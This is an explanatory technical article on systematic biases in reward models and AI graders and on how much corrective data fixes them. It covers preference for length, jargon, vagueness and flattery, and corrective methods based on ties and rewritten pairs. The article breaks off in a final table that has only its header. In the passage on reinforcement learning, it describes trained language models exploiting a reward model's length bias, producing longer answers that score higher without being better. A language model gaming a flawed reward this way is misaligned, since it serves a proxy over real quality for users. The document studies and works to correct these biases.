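# How much corrective data it takes to fix systematic biases in reward models and AI graders

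## What is a systematic bias in a reward model or AI grader, and how is it measured?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response's quality. An AI grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that developers prompt or train to judge responses, usually by picking the better of two. Both stand in for human judgement, which is slow and costly to collect at the scale that training needs. Both also make errors in a consistent direction. For example, many favour long or flattering answers over better ones. Developers can try to correct such a bias with examples made for that purpose. The practical questions are how many examples the correction takes, when adding more stops helping, and whether the correction lasts. Psychologists have asked the same questions about training people out of errors of judgement.

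A reward model's scores matter because they are used to train language models and to select their responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes several candidates and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Developers mostly use AI graders to compare language models by win rate, but also use them to label training data.

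### From scores to preferences

Developers train a reward model on comparisons. Each example holds a prompt, a response that someone chose and a response that they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the scores to the choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

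That objective has no term for quality, so a reward model can learn any property that helps separate chosen from rejected responses, and length is an easy one to learn. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with the wrong term, entanglement, scored 4.47. The wrong sentence with an extra clause of padding scored 4.66, which by the formula gives it about a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

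### Bias and noise

Suppose a grader marks on a ten-point scale, adds one point to every long answer, and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of two points. A long answer worth 6 will get marks mostly between 5 and 9. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of marks, so the average of 100 independent marks has a standard deviation of only 0.2. But that average will still be around 7, because every mark includes the same one-point bias.

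When a grader votes between responses instead of giving them marks, repeating the vote and taking the majority can amplify its bias. If a grader picks the longer but worse of two responses 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent votes will pick it about 98% of the time.

Repeated votes from a real grader are not independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) polled a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 419 deliberately tricky pairs. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5% and the majority of five 48.2%. In juries made of a single Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, so each further vote mostly repeated the first.

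Panels of different models do better in principle, because different biases can partly cancel. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the largest source of disagreement between grader designs, and that three-judge panels that could repeat a model did worse than panels of three different models. But Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent, and voting can't remove a bias that every member shares.

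Stronger graders can still be biased. In the same tests, the measured bias towards padded responses fell from 0.547 for the weakest grader to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two responses was reversed.

### How length bias gets from the data into the model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured length bias in three open preference datasets and in reward models trained on them. They counted how often the longer response was preferred in each dataset, then trained a reward model on it. Each model scored eight responses per prompt, and they computed the correlation between score and length for each prompt and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 means that longer responses always score higher, and 0 means that the score does not tend to rise or fall with length.

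| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Reward-length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on a question site | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The usual summary, that reward models amplify a mild imbalance in the data, is right about the consequences, but the two right-hand columns measure different things. A model that added a hundredth of a point per word and had learned nothing else would show a correlation of 1. The high correlations therefore partly reflect how little else these models had learned. The WebGPT model, for example, agreed with only 61.5% of held-out human choices. The dataset with the mildest imbalance also produced the strongest correlation, so the size of the imbalance does not by itself determine the size of the bias.

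To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin by which the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one in each pair during training. The margin stayed near zero on most pairs. The pairs with large margins were mostly ones in which people had preferred the longer response, and when the model scored the rejected response much higher, that response was usually the longer one. A small set of easy, length-biased examples seems to cause much of the bias. Balancing the data so that long and short responses won equally often did not always help. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62.

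A small but consistent bias is enough to steer a language model, because training favors whatever scores even slightly higher. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average response from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230, and length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. A model trained with length as its only reward beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the one trained on the real reward model.

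### Skew and miscalibration

Correlations over ordinary responses mix the effect of length with the effects of features that vary with it, since a longer answer may also be more complete. A cleaner test uses counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them). GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so both responses carry any marks left by rewriting.

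Each feature had 100 queries. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from real chatbot traffic. Those for sycophancy stated an opinion, and those for vagueness asked about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

Write m = 1 when the model picks the version with more of the feature, and h = 1 when the human majority does. Over N pairs,

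skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is how often the model prefers the response with the feature, and miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with people. Miscalibration is at least as large as the gap between the model's skew and the human skew, and it can be far larger. For example, if a model and a group of people each prefer the longer response in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both skews are 50% and miscalibration is 100%.

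Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, and three AI graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Before any correction, the reward models on average chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for both vagueness and jargon, and in 39.4% across all five features.

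The other two features don't fit this pattern. Reward models chose the list-structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only around 15%. On sycophancy, reward models and AI graders were biased in opposite directions. The reward models chose the flattering version less often than people did, while the graders chose it in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with roughly 50% for people.

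For jargon, the model's skew and the human skew are 26.6 points apart, but the model and people disagree on more than 50% of pairs. So in at least a tenth of the pairs, people must be choosing the jargon version and the model the plain one. Reducing the model's preference for jargon won't correct those pairs. A correction can therefore bring the model's skew exactly to the human level and still leave many pairs misjudged.

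### What counts as unbiased

Bharadwaj and colleagues take the human skew as the target, because a skew of 50% is usually not neutral. The reward models' 47.5% skew on jargon was more than twice the human rate. Their 89.5% skew on structure was about right, so pushing it down to 50% would have created a new error. *Auditing the Judge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, similarly criticizes earlier lists of AI grader biases for being weakly grounded in how people actually judge.

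The human judgments used as the target are imprecise, though. After ties and split votes are removed, the length figure rests on 89 pairs, so the share of about one third is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Judgments on individual pairs are even less reliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 when all three people concur and two thirds when one dissents, and report 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would score roughly 71 to 75% on that scale, depending on how often they called a tie. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but three of the study's authors did the judging. For length and sycophancy, the overall human share is therefore more reliable than the majority verdict on any one pair, and even an excellent model would show considerable miscalibration.

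Some of this disagreement is real difference of opinion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the causes of annotator disagreement and found that most of it came from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, so averaging over more annotators would not remove it. People also share some of the biases found in reward models and AI graders. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis. A reward model that matched human judgments perfectly would have the same preferences.

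When a question has a checkable answer, correctness can replace the human majority as the standard. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses school mathematics problems and requires that length not affect the reward once correctness is fixed. Long and short responses need not score the same in general, since a longer answer is sometimes better. In the paper's test, a reward model should pick a correct answer over a wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is about 170 or 480 words long.

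### RM-Bench and its splits

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, the most common test of style bias in reward models, on the same principle. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a good response and a bad one. Both responses come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. RM-Bench compares every version of the good response with every version of the bad one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt, divided into three splits.

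- **Easy:** the good response has the richer style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the bad response has the richer style.

A reward model unaffected by style would score the same on all three, while one that judged only by style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B, an older model in the 2024 results, scored higher on Hard (69.4%) than on Easy (57.5%), which suggests that it penalizes rich style.

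In 2024 the model with the best average scored below chance on Hard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) beat that result with models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. The best of these models also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a new reward model on the data used to train the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and found that this older data still produces the old bias.

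| Reward model | Reported by | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with reversed pairs added | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

A reward model with a high Hard score can still be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on their mathematics problems, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. An older model had the usual bias towards verbose answers, but several of the newer ones penalised verbosity so heavily that they scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

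Computing the reward-length correlation across pooled prompts can hide this overcorrection. Rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose with length when pooled over many prompts (a correlation of 0.27), although Fein and colleagues count it among the models that overcorrect. Pooling mixes the model's length bias with differences in how long an answer each question needs. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one for a language model's final output. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five reward models on general chat prompts.

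## Why can a few examples correct a bias that a large dataset produced?

The older Skywork data contains 80,000 comparisons, and reward models trained on it favor long and vague answers. Correcting them can take far fewer comparisons, because ordinary comparisons mix the effect of length with the effects of other features, while a pair of equally good answers that differ only in length isolates the effect of length.

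*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes a simple kind of model and explains why more data of the same kind leaves a bias in place, and why data built differently can reduce it.

### How a spurious feature gains weight

In a log-linear model, the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features, and training changes only the weights. Some features, such as correctness, make a response better, while spurious features only correlate with being preferred. Moya and colleagues analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They show that training a linear reward model is a special case of the same equations.

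Their general formula becomes short with one quality feature and one spurious feature, length. For each training pair, let c be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and let s be the winner's length minus the loser's. As long as score gaps stay small, training settles on

length weight = 2 × (mean(s) − b × mean(c)) / (mean(s²) − b × mean(cs))

where b = mean(cs) / mean(c²) is the extra length that comes with each unit of extra quality. The numerator is the winners' average lead in length, minus the lead that their higher quality would account for.

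Length can gain weight because winners are longer on average, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. It can also gain weight because length and quality vary together, so training can't fully separate them, which they call correlation leakage. They prove that either one gives length a nonzero weight for all but a negligible set of possible averages and correlations.

That negligible set includes an important case. If the model's quality feature measures quality perfectly, quality alone decides the labels, and the features are normally distributed, then winners are longer by exactly the amount their quality accounts for. The numerator is therefore zero, and length gets no weight.

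Real reward models measure quality imperfectly, so length can give them extra information about it. Suppose no label depends on length, half the variance in the quality feature is noise, and length has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. With both features scaled to the same spread, the formula gives length 47% as much weight as the quality feature. So a reward model can learn a length bias even when the annotators don't have one.

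### Why more of the same data does not help

Every term in the formula is an average over the kind of data in the training set. Adding more pairs of the same kind makes the estimates of those averages more precise but doesn't change the averages themselves. Moya and colleagues therefore split a model's error on new data into two parts. The first comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for n pairs and d features. The second comes from the weight on spurious features and stays the same as n grows.

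In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on data with strong spurious features. The correlation was reversed at test time, so that the better option had the less attractive spurious features. The network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, well below chance, and this barely changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

The second kind of error does no harm while the correlation holds. A model that relies on length will do well on test pairs in which longer answers are usually better. But using a reward model tends to break the correlation, because reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both favor high-scoring responses, including ones that are long without being good.

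The remedy is data in which the spurious feature varies but quality does not. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) makes a related case from the theory of causation, recommending targeted interventions in data collection because observational data has inherent limits. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. Each tie is a pair of responses that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features, with the "winner" chosen at random. The training method stays the same.

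### The push from one tie

Suppose responses A and B are equally good but A is longer, and let m = r(A) − r(B) be the difference between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model's probability that A is preferred to B is σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

If the label names A as the winner, training pushes the gap up with a strength of 1 − σ(m), which is the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If the label names B, training pushes the gap down with a strength of σ(m). Each label occurs half the time, so the average downward push is

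½ × σ(m) − ½ × (1 − σ(m)) = σ(m) − ½ = ½ tanh(m/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero at m = 0. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Selective Tie Learning* and use it to choose which ties to train on. The push is the amount by which the model's probability for the longer response exceeds 50%. It changes the length weight in proportion to the difference in length, but doesn't directly affect the quality weight because the two responses don't differ in quality.

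In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, two responses gave the same wrong term, so the pair could be labeled a tie. The reward model scored the padded response 0.19 points higher, which gave it a 54.7% chance of winning. Training on the pair as a tie would push the two scores together with a strength of 0.047, about a tenth of the maximum of 0.5.

A tie thus corrects most when the bias is strongest, and does nothing once the bias is gone. Cutting the gap from 4 points to 2 weakens the push by only about a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38, but below about one point, halving the gap nearly halves the push. A strong bias can therefore shrink at an almost steady rate at first, then more slowly.

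### How many ties it takes

When ties go into the training set alongside the original pairs, the original pairs continue to favor the biased weight. The result is a compromise, and a quadratic approximation shows where it falls. For a small gap, the loss on a tie rises as m²/8. The loss on the N original pairs is also roughly quadratic, with its minimum at the biased weight w₀. Adding T ties moves the minimum to

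w = w₀ / (1 + T/K), where K = N × v / d²

Here d is the difference in length within a tie, and v is the mean squared difference in length within the original pairs, leaving out the part that differences in quality explain. Moya and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form.

K is the number of ties that halves the bias. The table below is calculated from the formula and is not a result from either paper. It assumes d² is five times v, the ratio Moya and colleagues used in their tests on linear models.

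| Ties added | Bias left | Ties for 5,000 original pairs | Ties for 80,000 original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 3K | 25% | 3,000 | 48,000 |
| 9K | 10% | 9,000 | 144,000 |

Each further halving takes about twice as many new ties as the one before. K also grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so under this approximation a few ties are not enough when they are mixed into a large training set. The most direct way to lower K is to use ties whose responses differ more in length. The number of ties needed falls with the square of d, so doubling the length difference within each tie cuts that number by three quarters.

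Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 comparisons of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities decided which hotel was better, but features such as street number, building age and lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. With ordinary DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, but only 64% of the time when they reversed the correlation. Making ties 30% of the training set raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87% and left accuracy on the similar data at 92%. Ties with less useful contrast raised accuracy on the reversed data to only 77%.

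They also raised the share of ties from zero to 10%, or about 560 ties, which improved accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points. Raising it to 50%, or 5,000 ties, brought the total gain to 22.3 points, so the first 560 ties produced about half of the improvement.

Accuracy is an indirect measure of the bias. *Selective Tie Learning* also reports the squared score gap between responses of equal quality, and the square root of that value can replace w in the formula. The paper covers a similar hotel task and a task in which safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones, each with 5,000 original pairs. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the gap that remained after adding randomly chosen ties. This comparison is not in the paper, and it uses a single fitted K for each task, 350 for hotels and 460 for emojis.

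| Task | Ties added | Gap left, measured | Gap left, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 500 | 43% | 41% |
| Hotels | 1,000 | 26% | 26% |
| Hotels | 2,000 | 13% | 15% |
| Emojis | 500 | 50% | 48% |
| Emojis | 750 | 36% | 38% |
| Emojis | 2,000 | 18% | 19% |

Results on both tasks follow the predicted curve, with a K of 7 to 9% of the original dataset. The fit is closer than expected, because the score gaps in these models started at around 5 points, far outside the range where the quadratic approximation is accurate. The measurements also come from only three random versions of the training data. If K grows in proportion to the dataset, halving a bias learned from 80,000 pairs would take roughly 5,600 to 7,400 ties of the same kind. Neither paper tests this in a language model.

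### Correcting a model after training

A developer can fine-tune an already biased model on corrective examples alone. The loss is then computed without the original pairs, so it doesn't matter how many there were. The correction depends on how far the fine-tuning moves the weights, which in turn depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate (the size of each step).

In the same quadratic approximation, each training step on ties removes a fixed fraction of the remaining bias. If a step removes 1%, halving the bias takes 69 steps and cutting it to a tenth takes about 230, or 3.3 times as many. In mixed training, cutting the bias to a tenth takes nine times as many ties as halving it. The calculation is the same whether the steps use new ties or repeat old ones, so a hundred ties used ten times would have the same effect as a thousand used once, provided that the hundred represent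 the bias well.

This is the main theoretical reason why a small set can be enough, but it also carries a risk. With no original pairs in the loss, nothing maintains the weights on real quality, so random labels will shrink those weights too if the tied responses differ slightly in quality. Moya and colleagues show that such near-ties still work when the responses differ much less in quality than in the spurious features, but their analysis includes the original pairs in training.

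Ordinary tied pairs can do harm even there. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that in translation and summarization, training on tied pairs reduced the performance of standard DPO but not of variants that model ties explicitly. Two responses that are equally good overall may still have different strengths, and random labels then weaken real signals of quality.

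### Ties and one-sided pairs

Another way to correct a length bias is to train on pairs in which the longer response always loses. Each label then pushes the gap m down with strength σ(m), which is exactly 0.5 more than the downward push from a tie label at the same gap.

| Score gap in favor of the longer response | Downward push from a tie | Downward push from a one-sided pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
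| 2 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| −2 | −0.38 | 0.12 |

One-sided pairs work faster than ties, especially against a weak bias. But they still push at half strength when the bias reaches zero, and the push never quite disappears after that. If the model overcorrects and comes to prefer the shorter response, ties push it back.

Suppose a developer mixes one-sided pairs of equally good responses into the original data, and the biased model starts with a one-point gap on them. Under the quadratic approximation, K/2 pairs bring the bias to zero, whereas K/2 ties would leave two thirds of it. But K one-sided pairs produce a reversed bias half as large as the original. The right number of pairs depends on how strong the bias was, so the developer has to measure the bias and stop adding pairs once it is gone. Some reward models penalize correct long answers,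 which suggests that they can overshoot in this way.

One-sided pairs are safer if the losing response is also worse. The difference in quality then helps to explain the label, so part of the update goes to the quality weight and less goes to the length weight. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the researchers behind the theory, describes such pairs, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. The post says that these pairs reduce the spurious weight more per example than ties do, but that developers can build them only for features they have already identified and can measure. Ties reduce the weight of any spurious feature that happens to differ between the tied responses, including ones that nobody has noticed.

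The post also considers having a careful judge pick the winner of each near-tie instead of choosing at random. This would keep a little information about quality, but a judge with even a slight preference for length will tend to pick the longer of two nearly equal responses, and training on those choices could strengthen the bias. Random labels avoid this problem, but someone still has to decide which responses are equally good. If they mistake polish for quality, the tied responses will be similarly polished, and training on them won't reduce the model's preference for polish.

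### Why one direction takes few examples

Correcting a known bias takes less data because it requires estimating only one weight, while the original training had to estimate the weights of every feature at once. Sampling error scales roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of examples, so estimating one weight instead of 1,000 takes about a thousandth of the data for the same precision.

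A small dataset can be enough to measure a bias. If the score gap between the long and short versions of a response has a standard deviation of one point across pairs, 100 pairs are enough to detect a bias of half a point with confidence. The error in the estimate is proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes 400 pairs.

A similar argument applies inside a neural network, which represents each response as a list of thousands of numbers. If the network encodes length linearly, then lengthening a response shifts that list in a consistent direction. Subtracting the short version's list from the long version's cancels most of the content they share, and averaging these differences over many pairs reduces the remaining noise. If the noise in one pair is three times as large as the shift, the average of 100 pairs will be about 17 degrees off the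 true direction, and the average of 900 about 6 degrees off. The model still has to be corrected once the direction is found, but a method that acts on the direction can work from a small set of examples because it doesn't have to outweigh the original data.

An early and influential version of this idea comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that relied on backgrounds, for example labeling a bird a waterbird because the photo showed water. They refitted only the network's last layer, using a small set of images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on each background. This matched or beat more complicated methods on the standard tests. The network had evidently already learned to recognize the birds as well as the backgrounds, but its last layer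 gave the backgrounds too much weight.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) later found that retraining the last layer helps even when the small set is not balanced, and that choosing examples on which models disagree reduces the need for labels. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical images and found that retrained models could still rely on spurious features, even when accuracy on the worst-affected group improved. Reward models have a similar structure, in which a last layer turns a language model's internal representation into a score, but the image results don't establish that reward models' biases sit in that layer.

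### Where the linear account may fail

The starting point of training doesn't affect the final linear model, because the loss has a single minimum and training that runs for long enough reaches it. Moya and colleagues confirmed this in *Selective Tie Learning* by training linear models on the original pairs plus ties, starting either from scratch or from the biased model. The accuracies were the same to many decimal places.

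Language models behaved differently. On the hotel task, the typical score gap between equally good responses was 5.2 points before correction. Training a fresh copy of Llama on the original pairs and 2,000 ties reduced the gap to 0.7, but continuing to train the biased model with the same data and settings raised it to 5.7. Continued training also raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 30% to 80%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that it had removed much of the bias. On the emoji task, continued training likewise raised accuracy and slightly widened the gap.

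With only 100 ties, chosen for their large score gaps, continued training reached 67% accuracy on the hotel test, compared with 56% for a fresh start. Moya and colleagues suggest that adding many ties changes the objective so much that the biased model becomes a poor place to start. Alternatively, one pass through the data at a low learning rate may have been too little to undo gaps of that size. They didn't vary the number of steps or the learning rate, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

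The approximation also assumes small score gaps. Its error in the predicted probability is below 0.02 for gaps of up to one point, but can reach 0.12 at two points. A linear model's features also stay fixed, but a neural network can change how it represents its features. In the small network that scored 25% on the reversed test, making ties a quarter of the training data raised accuracy to about 70%. Its accuracy was still about 45 percentage points higher when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it, compared with 70 points without the ties.

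K may also vary between models trained on the same kind of data. Qwen3-4B, a larger model from another family, had a K of about 600 on the hotel task, compared with 350 for Llama by the same calculation. However, the Qwen figure comes from a single run with somewhat different settings.

Some biases may not correspond to a single weight. For example, lowering a reward model's weight on jargon can't correct the pairs in which people chose the version with jargon and the model did not. To correct those, the model has to learn when jargon suits the question, and it can't learn that from pairs labeled as ties, in which jargon never affects the label.

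## How many examples does fine-tuning need?

Researchers have fine-tuned reward models against a known bias with 500 to more than 400,000 examples. The more informative experiments used the small sets. With 750 to 1,000 rewritten examples per bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues brought four reward models' average preference for jargon down to about the human level and roughly halved their preference for vague answers. The same method only partly corrected the length bias and slightly worsened agreement with people on sycophancy and list structure. None of the correction studies below varied the number of examples while holding everything else fixed, so their results don't show how the effect changes with the number of examples.

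### Making a corrective example

The method is counterfactual data augmentation, which turns existing preference pairs into corrective ones without new human labels. It has four steps.

1. Label both responses in each pair of the original training data for the bias. GPT-4o did this for structure, jargon and vagueness, and a length count did it for length.
2. Take pairs in which neither response shows the bias, and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it.
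3. Pair the original chosen response with the rewritten one, and keep the original verdict.
4. Fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs. For structure and jargon, the training set also included 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, to keep it closer to ordinary use.

Suppose a user asks about the health benefits of exercise, and the rejected response mentions blood pressure and body weight in plain words. The rewrite might use the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead. The rejected response was already worse than the chosen one, and technical wording doesn't fix it, so the original label should still hold. A reward model biased toward jargon will sometimes score the rewrite above the chosen response, and those mistakes produce the largest updates.

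These are one-sided pairs in which the loser is also worse, so they can still overshoot.

The weak point is the assumption that the rewrite adds only the bias. A longer version of a poor answer may also add something the original lacked, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe no check that the chosen response is still better. Their selection rule for length is also unclear. They count the longer response in each pair as the biased one, so only pairs of exactly equal length would be free of the bias.

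The model might also learn to reject GPT-4o's wording, since GPT-4o wrote the losing response in every new pair but usually not the winning one. The test guards against this because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair. But the same rewriting prompts produced the biased responses for both training and testing, so the results apply most directly to biased text of that kind.

### What 500 to 1,000 examples changed

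The four reward models had already trained on about 80,000 pairs, so each corrective set was about 1% as large. Fine-tuning made three passes through the examples and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives the average change across the models, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. "Disagreement" means miscalibration against the human majority.

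| Bias | Rewritten examples | Change in skew | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

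The jargon skew fell from 47.5% to 21.7%, close to the 20.9% for people. The length skew fell from 60.1% to 44.9%, a little over half of the way to the 33.7% for people. Across all five biases, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and all of the net improvement came from jargon and vagueness.

Together, the two columns of changes give an estimate of how many of the altered verdicts were right. If every altered verdict moved away from the response with the feature, the drop in skew is the number of altered verdicts per 100 pairs, and the drop in disagreement is the number that became right minus the number that became wrong.

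| Bias | Verdicts that became right, per 100 pairs | Verdicts that became wrong, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 26 | 4 |
| Jargon | 21 | 4 |
| Length | 9 | 6 |
| Structure | 3 | 7 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 6 |

About 61% of the verdicts that fine-tuning changed on the length pairs became right. The paper's averages imply that reversing the models' choices of longer responses at random would have been right up to 58% of the time. So fine-tuning made the models choose longer responses less often, without clearly teaching them which long responses people dislike. There may have been little to learn, since the three people judging each length pair agreed about as often as they would by chance.

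The models needed no downward correction for structure or sycophancy, because they already chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often. The new examples therefore pushed them away from the human rates. The intervals for both biases include zero, so the evidence for this harm is no stronger than the evidence for the gain on length.

The intervals are also wider than necessary. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated them as if the scores before and after training came from different sets of pairs, but the models judged the same pairs both times. A paired calculation would narrow them, but for a single model with these changes, the interval on length disagreement would still extend at least eight points either way, so it would include zero.

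The result depended on more than the number of examples. The listed batch size (the number of examples per update) was 16 for the two smallest models and 2 for the largest. If those are the effective sizes, 1,000 examples produced about 190 updates in the small models and 1,500 in the large one. Training also cut off inputs at 512 tokens, so the model may never have seen some of the padding in long responses, which could partly explain why length bias improved less.

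The models seemed to keep their general ability, as their average scores on RewardBench, a common test of reward models on chat, safety and reasoning, barely changed. This is weak evidence, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 often brought no improvement on newer tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves call RewardBench a coarse measure.

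### Three biases at once

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the models on a combined set of 1,500 examples, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. They did this to test whether one correction can handle several biases, but the results also show roughly what happens with fewer examples of each bias.

| Bias | Skew before | Skew after the separate run | Skew after the joint run |
|---|---|---|---|
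| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | just over 23% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | about 31% | 38.5% |

Half as many examples gave almost as large a correction for length and three quarters of the effect for vagueness. Disagreement with people fell by 3.6 points on length, 15.1 on jargon and 17.9 on vagueness, close to the reductions in the separate runs. The average RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

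These numbers don't support a dose-response curve. The joint run had 1.5 times as many examples in total as the largest separate run, and examples of one bias may help with another, since padded answers are often vague too. Each skew is also uncertain by about ten points either way. Still, the comparison suggests that the second 500 length examples added little, and that the remaining gap to the human rate isn't due to a shortage of examples.

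### Targeted pairs against ordinary data

A reward model might improve after fine-tuning simply because it has seen more good data. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't control for this, but *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does.

They first trained a language model to describe what a particular reward model rewards. To check a description, they added the described feature to the lower-scoring response in a pair, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and tested whether the scores changed as predicted. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this identified six suspected biases from only 50 pairs, including biases toward padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, and adding precise-sounding uncertainty ranges.

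For each suspected bias, they sampled 500 pairs from the same Skywork data and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response. They then used a second GPT-4o call to keep only the pairs in which the chosen response was still better and the feature appeared only in the rewrite. For RM-Mistral-7B, only 775 of the 3,000 candidates (500 for each of six biases) passed the filters, or about 130 per bias. If Bharadwaj and colleagues' unchecked rewrites had a similar failure rate, many of their 1,000 examples helped little.

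Of the other two reward models, FsfairX got 811 targeted pairs and a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model got 528. He et al. mixed each targeted set with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained a control on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows accuracy on two tests of susceptibility to superficial features.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary data only | Half targeted |
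|---|---|---|---|---|
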